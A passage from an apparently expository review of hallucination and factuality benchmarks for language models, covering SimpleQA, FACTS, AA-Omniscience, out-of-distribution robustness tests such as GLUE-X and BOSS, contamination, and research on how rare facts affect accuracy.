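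- A number was nearly right. One question was how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify. The expected answer was 200, and the model gave three per minute, or 180 per hour.
- The model claimed that the information did not exist or was hard to find.
- The model hedged without clearly refusing.

Because of the unusual setting, the experiment shows where the grader is weak but not how often it errs in normal use.

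Haas and colleagues then gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019, for instance, the accepted answer changed from exactly 8,282 to anything between 8,199 and 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. On the final version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 are only 0.4 points apart. Small gaps on such a leaderboard may therefore reflect the grading rules more than differences between the models.

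Newer tests use several graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a 2026 test of legal work in which models from three companies grade every criterion. Artificial Analysis, which measures and compares AI models, found little sign that the graders favoured models from their own makers. In a separate check for hallucination, one model lists assertions that seem to conflict with the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model decides whether each was rightly flagged. The check excludes citations to statutes and case law, so it would miss invented precedents, the best-known kind of legal hallucination.

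### SimpleQA and its corrected version

OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a deliberately narrow test of 4,326 short questions with short answers, on subjects from geography to television. OpenAI built it to be hard for the models of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. The narrow scope makes grading easy, but the test doesn't measure whether a model that does well on short answers is also accurate in long ones.

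The test became an industry standard, but it had many faults. Haas and colleagues found wrong answers in the key and many repetitive questions, including 119 about the founding of towns in Colombia. Nearly a third of the questions had a date as the answer. The team cut the set to 1,000 questions in several stages, removing duplicates, balancing the subjects, and correcting or discarding questions on which the sources disagreed.

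Haas and colleagues also dropped 809 questions for a reason that had less to do with quality: the websites with the answers restrict what AI companies may do with their content. They point out that some niche facts appear on very few sites. The test has therefore probably lost some of the facts least likely to appear in models' training data.

SimpleQA Verified also favoured difficult questions. Among similar questions, it kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, if there was one. This selection made the test harder, while correcting the answer key made it easier, and the average score barely changed. A score of 55 on SimpleQA Verified therefore does not mean that a model can recall 55% of any natural body of facts. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the original, which is unsurprising because its mistakes were used to select the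 questions.

Both versions sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The headline score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all n questions that the model answered correctly and the share of its m attempts that were correct. With c correct answers, this simplifies to:

F = 2c / (n + m)

The table shows results from September 2025 for four models that newer ones have since replaced. Figures are percentages except in the last two columns, and the last column is calculated from the others.

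| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude Opus 4, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The formula gives a little credit for declining to answer, since a smaller m raises the score, but correct answers count for much more. That weighting may suit someone looking up dates for a quiz, but the last column would be a better guide for a pharmacist.

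Haas and colleagues ran all the models without tools. They report that performance was nearly perfect with tools such as web search. SimpleQA Verified therefore tests what a model can recall from its parameters, and its scores are weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot is when it looks things up.

### Google DeepMind's FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google DeepMind, combines four tests: Parametric, for answers from memory; Search, for answers with a search tool; Grounding, for answers that must be based on a supplied document; and Multimodal, for questions that involve images. The overall FACTS Score is the average accuracy across the four tests, on both public and private questions.

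The questions in the Parametric test cover topics that many users had shown an interest in, unlike the obscure trivia of SimpleQA. The developers again kept only questions that were difficult for models. Wikipedia has to support every answer because the developers assume, as Bang and colleagues did, that models have trained on it. A wrong answer then suggests that the model failed to recall something from its training data.

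Each fact also has to be stable, like the capital of France, or tied to a date in the question, like the US president in 1995. This keeps the answer key valid for years, but it also means the Parametric test can't detect outdated knowledge, because none of its answers change.

The Grounding test began as a separate benchmark for long responses, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. The model receives a document and a request, and must fulfil the request using what the document contains. This tests faithfulness in the sense used earlier.

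Averaging the Grounding and Parametric scores combines faithfulness and factuality into one number. Scores of 80% on Grounding and 40% on Parametric contribute as much to the average as 60% on both, but a model with the first pair of scores is much better for summarising contracts and much worse for answering questions offline. The four separate scores are therefore more useful than the average, which readers can largely ignore.

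### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to measure what a model can recall and how it behaves when it can't. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. A program built on language models wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or rejected the weak ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It rejected a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation because that tests knowledge of a web page, not of the subject.

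The model has no tools. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, and they explain that no answer is better than a wrong one. The grader sorts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because the question calls for one decimal place, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers in these four classes, Jackson and colleagues define three scores:

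Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model got right and gives the share of the rest that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at its "high" setting had a hallucination rate of 81%, although it answered only about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly. It got 39 right, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16 right but also only about 22 wrong, so its index was slightly higher, at around −6. The hallucination rate also counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including those that Bang and colleagues would call factual errors.

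Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in that first round, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They add that no real model came close to this, since even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April 2026 with a score of 33, and by early September it listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In October it replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on this version because it omits questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

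Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These totals don't show how differently the first and third models behave. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly, with the rest partially correct or unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore safer for someone who can't check the answers, while Claude Fable 5.1 is more useful to someone who checks them all.

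Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Since it is not among the top three on the index, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The rate is even less informative for weak models. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, 1%, but this very small model presumably declined to answer almost every question. Artificial Analysis nevertheless counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its general ranking of models, with weights of 10% and 5%, so a model that never answered would still receive the full 5%.

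There is little sign so far of contamination from the public part of the question set. Across 86 models, average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. The benchmark's limited coverage is a larger problem, because every question calls for a short, exact answer from memory. On HalluHard, where models wrote longer answers over three turns of conversation, the best system that The Decoder reported still hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search switched on. That system, built on Claude Opus 4.5, is from late 2025. Its successors may well do better, but a high score on AA-Omniscience would not establish that they do.

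## What out-of-distribution means for a language model

A benchmark score measures a model's accuracy on one set of questions. How well it predicts accuracy on other questions depends partly on how those questions differ from the model's training data. Researchers describe such differences with probability distributions. They treat the training data as a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which assigns a probability to every pair of input x and correct output y. Data from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

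### Three ways for data to shift

There are two ways to factor a joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, people might use a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles to answer questions about news reports. The texts differ, but the right answer to a given question about a given text does not change.

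In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" is the same input before and after a change of government, but the right answer is different. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define both shifts and note that a concept shift can occur with or without a change in P(x).

In a label shift, which *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) lists alongside covariate shift, the mix of right outputs P(y) changes. Suppose that 10% of a model's training questions have no answer in the supplied text, and that a certain phrasing occurs in 60% of these unanswerable questions but in only 20% of the others. A question with that phrasing is then unanswerable with probability

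(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

so the model does best to answer it. If half of the questions in use are unanswerable, the same calculation gives 0.75, and the model should abstain. This example also shows that the categories overlap. P(y | x) has changed for that phrasing, so by the definition of Tamang and colleagues it is a concept shift too.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on simpler prediction models, divides shifts in a different way that better explains why a model fails. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered. In a correlation shift, a misleading pattern in the training data weakens or reverses in the test data. For instance, a model might learn that the answer is usually in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. It will then fail on texts where that sentence doesn't contain the answer, even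 if their subject is ordinary.

All of these definitions come from work on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model's pretraining text has no labels, so researchers have to decide what y stands for. If y is whatever people wrote, a popular misconception counts as the correct output in training. If y is the true answer, the misconception is an error in the data, and there is no distribution shift when a user asks about it. The second reading suits research on factuality better because it distinguishes facts that have changed from facts that people always got wrong.

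### Natural shift and deliberate alteration

A natural shift comes from a new topic, a new medium or the passing of time, without anyone trying to cause an error. In adversarial alteration, someone changes an input to make the model fail. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two questions about the best things in Hong Kong, one with the name misspelled as "Hog Kong". ChatGPT judged that the two questions had different meanings.

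The two kinds of robustness also have different mathematical goals. With ℓ for the size of an error and f for the model, adversarial training looks for the f that minimises

E [ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all small changes δ

OOD training minimises the average loss ℓ(f(x), y) over many possible distributions. OOD robustness therefore concerns the average case further from known inputs, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case close to a known input.

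*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* treats altered inputs as a form of distribution shift, sampled from a new distribution around the original one. This obscures a practical difference between synthetic and naturally occurring inputs. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) argue that synthetic inputs help with diagnosis but do not show how models perform "in the wild". For example, a model's failure rate on misspellings chosen to make it fail is not an estimate of its failure rate on ordinary misspellings.

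Some tests fall between the two. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, measures OOD robustness on 9,592 sentences that software has rewritten in another style, for instance by changing "do" to "doth". No attacker is involved, but few users write like that. Such sentences are also probably not new to a large language model, because the web has many copies of Shakespeare and old Bibles.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

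For most of the history of this research, "in-distribution" had a clear practical meaning. Researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a labelled dataset they chose. Test items from that dataset were in-distribution, and items from another dataset for the same task were OOD.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, applied this design to GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned models on the original training data for eight tasks and tested them on 15 other datasets. Models that had learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, for example, had to judge reviews of restaurants and products. In another task, models had to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the OOD version used news articles. (Five of the six people who wrote both the evaluation survey and the factuality survey of 2023 also worked on GLUE-X and on the ChatGPT study.)

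On GLUE-X's out-of-distribution tests, model scores fell by 20% on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62. People who received instructions and a few examples from the original datasets fell roughly 8%, from about 87 to about 80, though Yang and colleagues considered the human scores on three tasks provisional. Performance varied a lot by task. ELECTRA-large scored 94.67 on classifying the sentiment of unfamiliar reviews but only 37.85 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. None of the eight tasks requires a model to write an answer, so GLUE-X cannot measure hallucination.

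Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that earlier researchers had chosen datasets by popularity and that many pairs of training and test datasets hardly differed. For example, IMDb and SST, a common pair, both contain film reviews. A T5 model trained on Amazon product reviews scored higher on IMDb (92.69) than on other Amazon reviews (90.94).

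The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD datasets. It excludes datasets that are too close to the training data, measured by comparing the average of each dataset's text vectors, and takes at most one from any source. Among the rest, it gives priority to those on which the fine-tuned model did worst. For question answering, the training data are SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 93.14 on SQuAD to 63.77 on questions about CNN articles, 51.19 on questions that people wrote to fool a model, and 37.47 on quiz questions with search results.

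Yuan and colleagues selected for large drops, so these figures are a poor guide to how far accuracy falls on typical new data. Calderon and colleagues ran more than 14,000 natural domain shifts across seven tasks and concluded that hard test sets of this type tend to overstate the problem. BOSS is still a useful source of difficult cases, and it shows how the drop changes as models improve. As ID scores rose, OOD scores in sentiment analysis rose steadily but more slowly. In question answering, OOD scores hardly moved at first and then rose quickly. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, they fell at first and then rose.

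Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts such as word overlap before they learn the real task, which would explain the delay. In one case, OOD scores only fell, with the model getting worse on deliberately altered toxic comments as it got better at spotting toxic comments in the original data. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarizes all these results as "positive correlations", which leaves out the most informative ones.

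BOSS also evaluates language models that were not fine-tuned for the tasks, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003. On question answering, this model scored lower than the fine-tuned one on SQuAD (83.68 against 93.14) and on the CNN articles, but higher on the other two datasets. Yuan and colleagues recommend large language models for OOD inputs based on such results. However, the comparison is biased against fine-tuned models, because they chose the benchmark's datasets based on where a fine-tuned T5 model failed.

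*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls GLUE-X and BOSS highly complementary because their datasets overlap little. Both use film and Amazon reviews, but GLUE-X trains on film reviews and treats Amazon reviews as OOD, while BOSS does the reverse. Either choice makes sense for a model fine-tuned on one kind of review, but neither kind is clearly OOD for a chatbot trained on web text that includes both.

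### Why a smaller drop can belong to a worse model

The simplest measure of robustness is the absolute drop, acc₁ − acc₂, where acc₁ is the model's score on ID data and acc₂ is its score on OOD data. The relative drop divides this difference by acc₁. Both measures are flawed because a model that guesses at random scores equally badly on both and so has no drop.

Effective robustness corrects for the fact that models with higher ID scores usually have higher OOD scores as well. Taori and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary models, which predicts a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

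ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The table applies the measures to two models from GLUE-X as an example. It uses a straight line through the averages of the 19 fine-tuned models, acc₂ ≈ 1.1955 · acc₁ − 33.22, which is simpler than the curve Taori and colleagues used.

| | T5-small | BART-large |
|---|---|---|
| ID score | 80.35 | 87.05 |
| OOD score | 65.43 | 70.38 |
| Absolute drop | 14.92 | 16.67 |
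| Relative drop | 18.57% | 19.15% |
| OOD score predicted by the line | 62.84 | 70.85 |
| Effective robustness | +2.6 | −0.5 |

T5-small is more robust than BART-large on all three measures, but it scores almost five points lower on the OOD data, so BART-large is the better choice for those tasks. Yang and colleagues rank T5-small fifth and BART-large sixth by relative drop, while BART-large is fourth by OOD score and T5-small is twelfth.

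Taori and colleagues saw this problem. They added a measure that they called relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a particular intervention brings about:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model after the intervention. They regard an intervention as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. τ does not involve the ID score, so it has little in common with the relative drop, although the names are easy to confuse.

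Effective robustness still helps explain results. For image models, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that more training data of the same kind does not change effective robustness. A model can therefore become more accurate everywhere without becoming less sensitive to a shift.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, measured the effective robustness of more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 others as OOD. Architecture and size made little difference, and neither did two training methods designed to improve robustness. Models that answered from a prompt, with a few examples or none, had clearly higher effective robustness than fully fine-tuned ones. Even so, the best fine-tuned model was about as accurate on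 the OOD data as the best model that learned from examples in its prompt. Its effective robustness was lower because it scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD.

All of these measures compare against the ID score, but a drop from that score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, a drop of 15 points in both cases. If a model trained on the first new domain would score 80 there, the shift accounts for only 5 of the 15 points. If a model trained on the second would score only 70 there, the original model does better than the specialist.

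Calderon and colleagues call the usual comparison the source drop and the comparison with a specialist the target drop. In their experiments, a large source drop often occurred because the new domain was harder. The target drop is a better guide to whether unfamiliarity caused the decline, but it requires labelled training data from the new domain, which chatbot users rarely have. For prompted language models, they instead varied the domain of the examples in the prompt. This is a reasonable experiment, but it does not show whether the questions were new to the pretrained model.

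### ChatGPT and the missing training data

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in February 2023, soon after its release. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so to test out-of-distribution robustness they looked for datasets published after 2021, the last year they believed the training data covered. They chose 331 product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and 100 cases from DDXPlus, in which a model has to pick one of 50 diagnoses from a dialogue between doctor and patient. To test adversarial robustness, they used six sets of deliberately altered or difficult texts.

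ChatGPT had the lowest failure rate of the ten models on all six adversarial sets, but its rates were still high, from 18.0% to 55.3%. On the Flipkart reviews it scored 60.6, the same as DeBERTa-L, a downloadable model with 435 million parameters. On the diagnoses it scored 20.2, compared with 19.6 for text-davinci-003 and 4.0 for random guessing. With only 100 cases, the 0.6-point gap between the two OpenAI models is not meaningful. ChatGPT also tended to offer suggestions and advise further tests instead of naming one disease, which may be sensible in a chatbot but makes it harder to score as a classifier.

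The OOD part of the study has a larger gap because Wang, Hu and colleagues did not report scores on comparable older data. Without those scores, we cannot calculate a drop in performance, and a low score on DDXPlus may only mean that diagnosis is hard. They list experiments on data from before 2021 as future work. They also concede that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet, so the test data may not have been OOD for ChatGPT. They call the datasets "out-of-example", meaning that the particular items were absent from the training data.

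*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states the assumption that its test sets are OOD for the models. Yuan and colleagues are more careful, and accept only distribution shift over time as confirmed for large language models.

When researchers cannot inspect the training data, they have to use a stand-in for unfamiliarity. Four are available, and each has its own weakness:

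- The date of a text or event is the easiest to check. Material from after the knowledge cut-off cannot have been in the training data, but it may closely resemble older material. A review of a kettle from 2022 reads much like one from 2019.
- The domain, such as law or medicine, is easy to assign and matters to users. A domain that is new to a fine-tuned classifier may be thoroughly familiar to a model trained on much of the web.
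- The frequency of a name or fact in a public collection of text, such as Wikipedia, can suggest how often a model has met it. The estimate is only as good as the resemblance between that collection and the real training data.
- The likelihood of a text x of T tokens is available wherever the developer lets users see probabilities. The usual score is −(1/T) · log P(x), and a high value means that the model finds the text surprising. A false sentence in plain words can score as highly familiar, while a true one with an unusual name scores as strange.

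The stand-ins can give different results for the same question. "Who won yesterday's election?" is new by date, but its domain is common and its wording is very likely. "Who was the third abbot of this small monastery?" may be old by date but rare by frequency. Researchers who claim that a model fails on OOD inputs therefore need to specify which stand-in they used.

The GLUE-X, BOSS and ChatGPT results all come from models of early 2023 or before, so their scores are out of date. The tests have changed less than the models. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still presented BOSS as a notable benchmark for how well language models generalise to new distributions. *aiXamine* (2025) took its restyled sentences from an older test suite, DecodingTrust. Those sentences are based on SST-2, the collection of film reviews that GLUE-X uses as its familiar training data. A current model's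 high score on these tests would be weak evidence of robustness, because the test items may have entered its training data in the years since their release.

### When the test is not new

Contamination, the reverse of distribution shift, occurs when researchers believe a test is new to the model but its questions or answers were in the training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues decided against testing ChatGPT on GLUE and GLUE-X because its training data might have included all of GLUE. Yuan and colleagues warn that the language model results in BOSS may have the same problem.

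Contamination can look exactly like robustness. Suppose a model scores 80% on familiar questions and would score 60% on truly unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the supposedly unfamiliar questions have leaked and the model has memorised their answers, its score there becomes

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

The apparent drop shrinks from 20 points to 12, although the model handles new questions no better than before.

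GPT-3 generated the texts in two of BOSS's OOD datasets, one on toxic language and one on whether one sentence follows from another. Text-davinci-003 comes from the same family of models, so sentences that are unusual for a T5 model may be typical of text-davinci-003's output.

In tests of factual knowledge, it is important to separate the fact from the test question. Google DeepMind's Parametric test deliberately uses facts that models have probably read, so contamination means that the training data contains the question with its answer. A test of OOD robustness has stricter requirements, because many training sentences about the same fact would make the question familiar even if the question itself had never leaked.

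Keeping some questions private lets evaluators check for leaks, because a model that has memorised the public questions should do better on them than on private ones of equal difficulty. On AA-Omniscience, the average scores of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost equal, which is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions. It is weaker evidence about any single model, since one heavily contaminated model would barely change the average. It also doesn't show whether models have memorised older tests such as SQuAD, which have been public for much longer.

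### Where surveys put hallucination

Surveys differ on whether hallucination belongs under robustness. Chang and colleagues put factuality among the language tasks, hallucination under trustworthiness, and robustness under its own heading, though they say in a footnote that this is only one possible classification. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* also lists robustness and truthfulness as separate things to assess. By contrast, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat hallucination as part of OOD robustness, along with OOD detection and efficient fine-tuning methods.

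Chang and colleagues have some reason to separate factuality from hallucination. Accuracy on factual questions is performance on one task, while invented content can appear in any task, including translation and summarising. But a made-up date in an answer belongs under both headings, so a reader who consults only one will miss part of the evidence. Their separate heading for robustness is easier to defend, because robustness is a comparison between two sets of inputs. A model that gives false answers to 30% of familiar questions and 30% of unfamiliar ones is perfectly robust by any measure of the drop in performance, even though it hallucinates far too much.

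Zhang, Wu and colleagues observe that developers cannot retrain a whole language model every time knowledge changes. They ask how the model performs once its information is out of date, and say this problem is also known as hallucination. They are describing a concept shift, which fits the question about the prime minister well, but not an invented bookshop, where no knowledge has changed, or a summary that misreports a familiar kind of document.

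Their formula has the same limitation. For a shifted input X′ with the right output Y′, they require

LLM(X′) ∈ {Y′, NotKnown}, with 0 < d ≤ η

where d is the distance between the shifted distribution and the original one, and η is an upper limit on it. The formula has one real advantage over a plain accuracy score, because it accepts an admission of ignorance as a proper response to unfamiliar input. But a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would satisfy it. And since d must be greater than zero, it does not apply to errors on inputs that match the training data. In their description of hallucination, Zhang, Wu and colleagues write that it arises "particularly" with inputs outside the training distribution, which concedes that it also arises within it.

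Their scheme also splits hallucinations between categories. They place the consistency of generated text under adversarial robustness, as a matter of "noise decoding". A model that contradicts its own previous sentence would therefore fall under adversarial robustness, even if nobody had tampered with the input. A model that names a former prime minister as the current one would fall under OOD robustness.

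Chang and colleagues' arrangement is therefore better on this point. A robustness study can measure hallucination instead of accuracy, but classifying all hallucination under OOD robustness would assume that unfamiliar inputs cause it, which is what such a study has to find out.

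## Rare facts and facts newer than the training data

If unfamiliar inputs cause false answers, the effect should be clearest for facts that are rare in the training data or newer than it. Wang and colleagues include both cases among five causes of factual error within the model itself. The table lists these causes and adds whether each is a form of distribution shift.

| Cause | Example | Distribution shift? |
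|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge deficit | BloombergGPT, a finance model, correctly names the chief executive of the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, while the general model GPT-NeoX lists three other people | Yes, a covariate shift, because people ask about topics that the training data barely cover |
| Outdated information | ChatGPT, with data up to September 2021, has no record of the attack on Kyiv in February 2022 | Yes |
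| Failure to memorise | ChatGPT trained on Wikipedia but misses some questions that people wrote from Wikipedia | Not for a single question |
| Forgetting | Further training on new material erases something the model had learned | Only between stages of training, before anyone uses the model |
| Failure of reasoning | A model can name Tom Cruise's mother but cannot name her son when given her name | Partly, because the fact is familiar but this direction of asking is not |

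Failure to memorise is the hardest case to classify. The fact was in the training data, so a question about it is in-distribution in the most literal sense, but the fact may have appeared there only two or three times. Much of the research on rare, or long-tail, facts concerns this case.

### How a model stores facts

A language model has no table of facts to consult. Researchers think that it stores them mainly in its feed-forward networks, blocks of parameters that occur in every layer. Wang and colleagues summarise an account by Geva and colleagues in which each block works as a memory made of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, all of them vectors. The block compares x, the vector for the text so far, with every key and adds up the values according to how well their keys match:

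output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The function f suppresses weak matches. After "The capital of Australia is", x should match keys tuned to such text in training, and their values make "Canberra" more likely. With an unusual question, x may match the wrong keys, and the model then fails to produce a fact it has stored. This account comes mostly from studies of single facts, and Wang and colleagues caution that it is still an open problem how a model organises and connects its facts.

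Frequency matters because training changes the parameters only slightly each time a text comes up. A fact in 10,000 documents causes thousands of these changes, in many wordings. A fact in three documents causes very few, and later training on other material can undo them. (One theoretical lower bound on errors even depends on the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data.)

A model also has limited space for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year from a 500-year range takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500). At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could therefore hold at most about 220 million such years, if it stored nothing else. Training lowers the average prediction error, and common facts count for more in that average, so the model tends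 to store them first.

### Studies of rarity from 2022 and 2023

The most direct evidence comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They studied models with public training data, so they could count how often a fact appeared instead of relying on the usual stand-ins, such as Wikipedia traffic. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they used software to search the data for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for two large sets of trivia and search questions, across 2.1 terabytes of text.

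BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. These counts include many documents that don't answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 10 therefore corresponds to about three documents that give the answer.

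Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues then tested the cause directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the training data), and training the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

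This experiment is stronger evidence than any comparison between familiar and unfamiliar test sets, because the questions stayed the same and only the training data changed. However, it shows the effect in only one fairly small model.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and extrapolating this trend gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ parameters as an example of the size needed for "competitive" accuracy. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, because the trend was fitted to models no larger than BLOOM.

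In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a measure of rarity that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions that they generated from a database of facts, covering 16 kinds of relationship such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

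Popularity had little effect on accuracy for some relationships. Models could often guess a country from the sound of a name, so a correct answer did not always mean the model had stored the fact.

Kandpal and colleagues call scale highly beneficial for long-tail questions, while Mallen and colleagues found that it barely helped. The two teams probably disagree because they defined "rare" differently. Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions had up to 100 relevant documents and came from a set that, according to Mallen and colleagues, mostly asks about popular subjects.

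*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also shows how models fail. The researchers wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academics and general subjects, and told models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. They ranked the subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The head group is therefore tiny, and the tail contains more than 99.9% of the films. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

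| Model | Group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 46 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 65 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 71 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 86 |

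Both models gave fewer correct answers about rarer subjects, but GPT-4 also declined to answer more often and so gave fewer wrong answers. Llama 2 declined at almost the same rate in every group.

Rarity has a similar effect on longer texts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies of 183 people and grouped the results by how often each person appeared in a collection of training text. The share of ChatGPT's statements that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the most common people to 16% for the rarest. These figures exclude biographies that ChatGPT declined to write. PerplexityAI's score fell by half even though the system could search the web.

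### Whether larger models have closed the gap

The models in these studies are long out of date. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it, which an ordinary quiz does not do.

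The researchers tested storage by giving the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model had "encoded" the fact if it usually completed the passage correctly or answered a question placed at the end of it. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so two questions ask where Oasis played its first gig and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model "knew" the fact only if it usually answered all four correctly.

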